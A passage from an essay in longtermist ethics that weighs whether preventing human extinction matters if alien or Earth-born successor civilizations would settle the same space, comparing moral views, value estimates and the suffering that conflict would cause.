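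Others would also arrive later, after some stars had burned out. Riché guesses that this delay matters in 30 percent of cases and that 20 percent of the resources are lost then, which reduces the share others would recover from 84 percent to 79. The 20 percent is Riché's estimate for orange dwarf stars, which burn more slowly than the Sun, so the real loss could be larger. Even if half the resources were lost in those cases, others would still recover 71 percent.

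A successor from Earth could raise the share, because if humanity died out, the planet should stay habitable long enough for another species to develop technology. Riché's introduction quotes an exchange in which MacAskill says one could reasonably assign a 90 percent chance to such a successor and a 90 percent chance to aliens settling the same systems. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them would use the space is 99 percent. Ord replies that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect.

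Riché infers that if other civilizations would do as much good as ours, preventing extinction is 84 percent less important for the long-term future than it seems. The reduction falls to 42 percent if they would do only half as much good, and nobody can yet say with confidence how much good they would do compared with us.

### Whether we would be better than the others

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) makes the fullest case that humanity's expansion would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents will mostly want either roughly what we would want after careful reflection or things we find neutral, and that hardly any will want exactly what we find terrible. An AI that cares only about paperclips, for example, has no particular wish to prevent happiness. They therefore expect far more resources to go into creating happy minds than miserable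 ones.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognize that blackmail could lead someone to create minds designed to suffer, but expect this to use few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. That reason is not enough, because making threats can benefit the threatener on average even if carrying one out harms both sides. Their argument is also weak on harm done as a side effect, as they admit. For example, people who buy cheap meat don't want animals to suffer, but factory farms make the animals suffer anyway.

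Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect other civilizations to be worse than ours by our standards, because our values depend partly on human culture and brains. They show that this matters most to pessimists. Suppose an optimist thinks our expansion would create 2 units of good and 1 of bad, while a pessimist thinks it would create 1 of good and 2 of bad. Both think other civilizations would also create 3 units in total, but with half the ratio of good to bad that they expect from us.

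- For the optimist, others would create 1.5 of each, a net value of 0. Our expansion is still worth 1.
- For the pessimist, others would create 0.6 of good and 2.4 of bad, a net value of −1.8. If there is an 80 percent chance that they would take our place, our expansion is worth −1 + (0.8 × 1.8) = 0.44.

So the pessimist should want humanity to expand, as the lesser evil. This holds only if the other civilizations would create about as much of what we care about as humanity would. If they would create only half as much, the pessimist's total falls to −0.28. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that alien futures would often contain less good and less bad, because aliens would care about other things.

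DiGiovanni, who published a critique of their article in 2021, doubts that anyone knows enough to rank us above the civilizations that might replace us. People have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, in part, to animals. But they have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and they are unusual among primates in how readily they plan attacks. Someone who thinks our expansion would be bad should favor it only if the other civilizations would be more than 1/p times as bad as us, where p is the chance that they would replace us. That threshold is 1.25 times as bad at p = 0.8 and five times as bad at p = 0.2. Any disadvantage from arriving late raises it.

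Tomasik thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien species, because humans value compassion highly and another species would probably value something else more. A successor from Earth could be gentler than us if it resembled bonobos, or harsher if it resembled chimpanzees. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to settle space must first have learned to cooperate. Tomasik replied that it might have done so through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty that didn't extend to outsiders. Human-like minds might suffer in ways we recognize more easily, which could make our own expansion look worse than an alien one.

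Expansion may favor certain values. Jim Buhler, whom Riché quotes, asks whether we have good reasons to prefer that humans rather than aliens fill our corner of the universe. He has also argued that the civilizations that take the most space will tend to be those that want it most. Suppose half of civilizations want to spread life, whatever that life is like, and expand at 80 percent of light speed. The other half expand only under conditions that protect against suffering, and their caution slows them to 70 percent. The volume a civilization can fill grows with the cube of its speed, so if nothing blocked either group, the first would take 60 percent of the space.

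The effect could be smaller than that. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report an argument by Paul Christiano that competition selects for patience, and that an altruist who plans for the very long term also has reason to gather resources before spending them. Carl Shulman adds that altruists would be only slightly slower. Tomasik thinks the argument is valid but points out that humane values have only mild control over events now. If selection favors indifference to suffering, it would also do so among our own descendants, so it counts against us as well as the aliens.

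Riché argues that because we know so little, we should treat our civilization as average until we learn more. This seems slightly too pessimistic about humans, because we are judging by our own values, and our descendants are more likely than aliens to inherit some of them. But this advantage might be small, and it disappears if our descendants lose control to an AI that shares none of those values.

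### How moral views change the verdict

Classical utilitarianism adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, so enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Some views give suffering more weight, and others hold that creating a happy life has no value although creating a miserable one is bad. The table applies a version of each to the same figures, treating the values of 1 and 0.5 as happiness. The columns differ in how much suffering other civilizations' conflicts would cause if we stayed home, compared with 0.1 per unit if we expand.

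| Moral view | None (and no waste) | Half as much | The same | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Suffering counts ten times | −0.45 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Creating happy lives has no value | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

With these figures, a classical utilitarian favors expansion in every column. This would change only if our descendants' lives were much worse than assumed, or if conflict added far more suffering. For the other two views, the answer depends on what the aliens are like. Someone who sees no value in creating happy lives should oppose expansion unless aliens would cause at least 1.25 times as much suffering as our descendants would with the same resources.

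DiGiovanni defends giving priority to suffering with a thought experiment called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It compares a world where everyone is extremely happy with one that contains a huge number of people in torment and a far larger number whose lives are barely worth living. If there are enough of these barely good lives, classical utilitarianism ranks the second world higher. People who reject this can hold that no amount of mild happiness makes up for extreme suffering. On that view, a future with many more happy beings than miserable ones could still be bad. DiGiovanni admits that suffering-focused views also have implications that are hard to accept, and asks for uncertainty between them and classical utilitarianism rather than quickly settling on either.

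Another of DiGiovanni's arguments applies to people who weigh happiness and suffering equally. Many philosophers think a very good future needs several things together, such as freedom, knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. Intense pain, however, is bad by itself. If they are right, a future that goes moderately wrong would lose most of the good but keep the bad, and only the rare excellent futures could make up for it.

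Whether expansion is net negative can also depend on how different animals are weighted. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which people like us spread humans, farm animals and wildlife through space, the result was positive if they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative if they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight. They have little confidence in the model's inputs and rely more on their argument about what future agents will want.

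They offer people who care mainly about suffering a different reason for hope, which is that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Their rough estimate assumes a 20 percent chance that such suffering exists, and that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go to reducing it. If future agents spend 40 times as much on helping as on deliberately doing harm, they would relieve about twice as much suffering as they created. DiGiovanni thinks no one should assume a ratio above 10 to 1, partly because well-meaning people may spread life that suffers. At 10 to 1, future agents would relieve only half as much suffering as they created. The break-even ratio is 20 to 1, and no evidence available today could distinguish a ratio of 10 to 1 from one of 40 to 1.

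Even people who see no value in creating happy lives have a strong reason to prevent extinction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean billions of premature deaths among people already alive. Humanity's existence may also have a value of its own, beyond the welfare of future people, as some theorists discussed in Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* believe. Both considerations support survival much more clearly than they support settling other galaxies.

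### Whether to expand, how fast, and how well prepared

Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat a future with humans as one in which humans settle space, because nearly all the people who might ever live would live in space. That makes sense for estimating the value of survival, but surviving doesn't commit humanity to expanding. A common reply to pessimists is that humanity should survive and let wiser descendants decide whether to expand.

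Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds little, and illustrate the problem with invented values for expansion:

| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing suffering matters most** | −100 | −10 |
| **Creating happiness matters too** | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents would decide not to expand in the −10 case, which becomes 0, but indifferent agents would still expand in the −100 case. The option therefore raises the average only to −1.25. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* also concludes that we can't rely on future agents to avoid suffering risks by default. It recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and rejects making extinction more likely. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) similarly argues that even if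 we should be very risk-averse about terrible futures, reducing the dangers ahead might be better than hastening the end of humanity.

Delaying settlement would lose only a tiny share of the total, though the loss looks enormous in absolute terms. Cook cites a lower bound by Bostrom of 10¹⁴ human lives lost for every second of delay. A million years of delay would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies within reach, by Ord's figures, and a star like the Sun would use up about 0.01 percent of its lifetime. If people used that time to reduce the suffering from our conflicts from 0.1 to 0.09 per unit, the total of 0.55 would rise by almost 2 percent, about sixty times the share lost to the delay.

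That calculation supports pausing for a purpose, but not waiting indefinitely. It also assumes that everybody waits. If one group left early, it could take nearby systems permanently, and the groups that waited would lose their influence over how settlement went.

Preparation could matter more than either of the other choices. Cook expects humanity to hand over much of its future to AI, deliberately or not, and thinks the values, decision rules and commitments of the first such systems may become permanent. If so, designing these systems to avoid conflict with other civilizations would be one of the few ways people alive now can affect a meeting hundreds of millions of years away. Magnus Vinding, whom Riché also quotes, warns that safety work focused only on human survival, or only on human suffering, would probably neglect our effect on those civilizations.

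Riché wants people who care about the long-term future to change their priorities. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that an AI with good values expands from Earth, a 40 percent chance that one with bad values does, and a 20 percent chance that nothing does. One project would halve the risk that nothing expands, with the added probability split evenly between good and bad AI. Another would stop half of the bad AI systems from expanding, for example by giving early systems a preference against settling space that developers could remove once they trusted the AI. In this example, a good expansion has a value of 1 and a bad one has a value of 0.

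| | Good AI expands | Bad AI expands | Nothing expands | Value if space stays empty | Value if others fill it, worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Prevent extinction | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Keep bad AI at home | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Preventing human extinction is the better project if no other civilization would settle the space that humanity would have used. If civilizations of average quality would settle it instead, preventing extinction adds nothing to total long-term value, though it benefits people alive today just as much. If a bad AI would cause great suffering, preventing it from spreading into space would be valuable even in an otherwise empty universe.

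The value of reducing conflict depends much less on who else is out there. Halving the suffering that our own conflicts cause raises every total in the table of moral views, by 0.5 if suffering counts ten times as much and by 0.05 on the other two views. People who disagree about whether humanity should expand could therefore still work together to make any expansion less dangerous.
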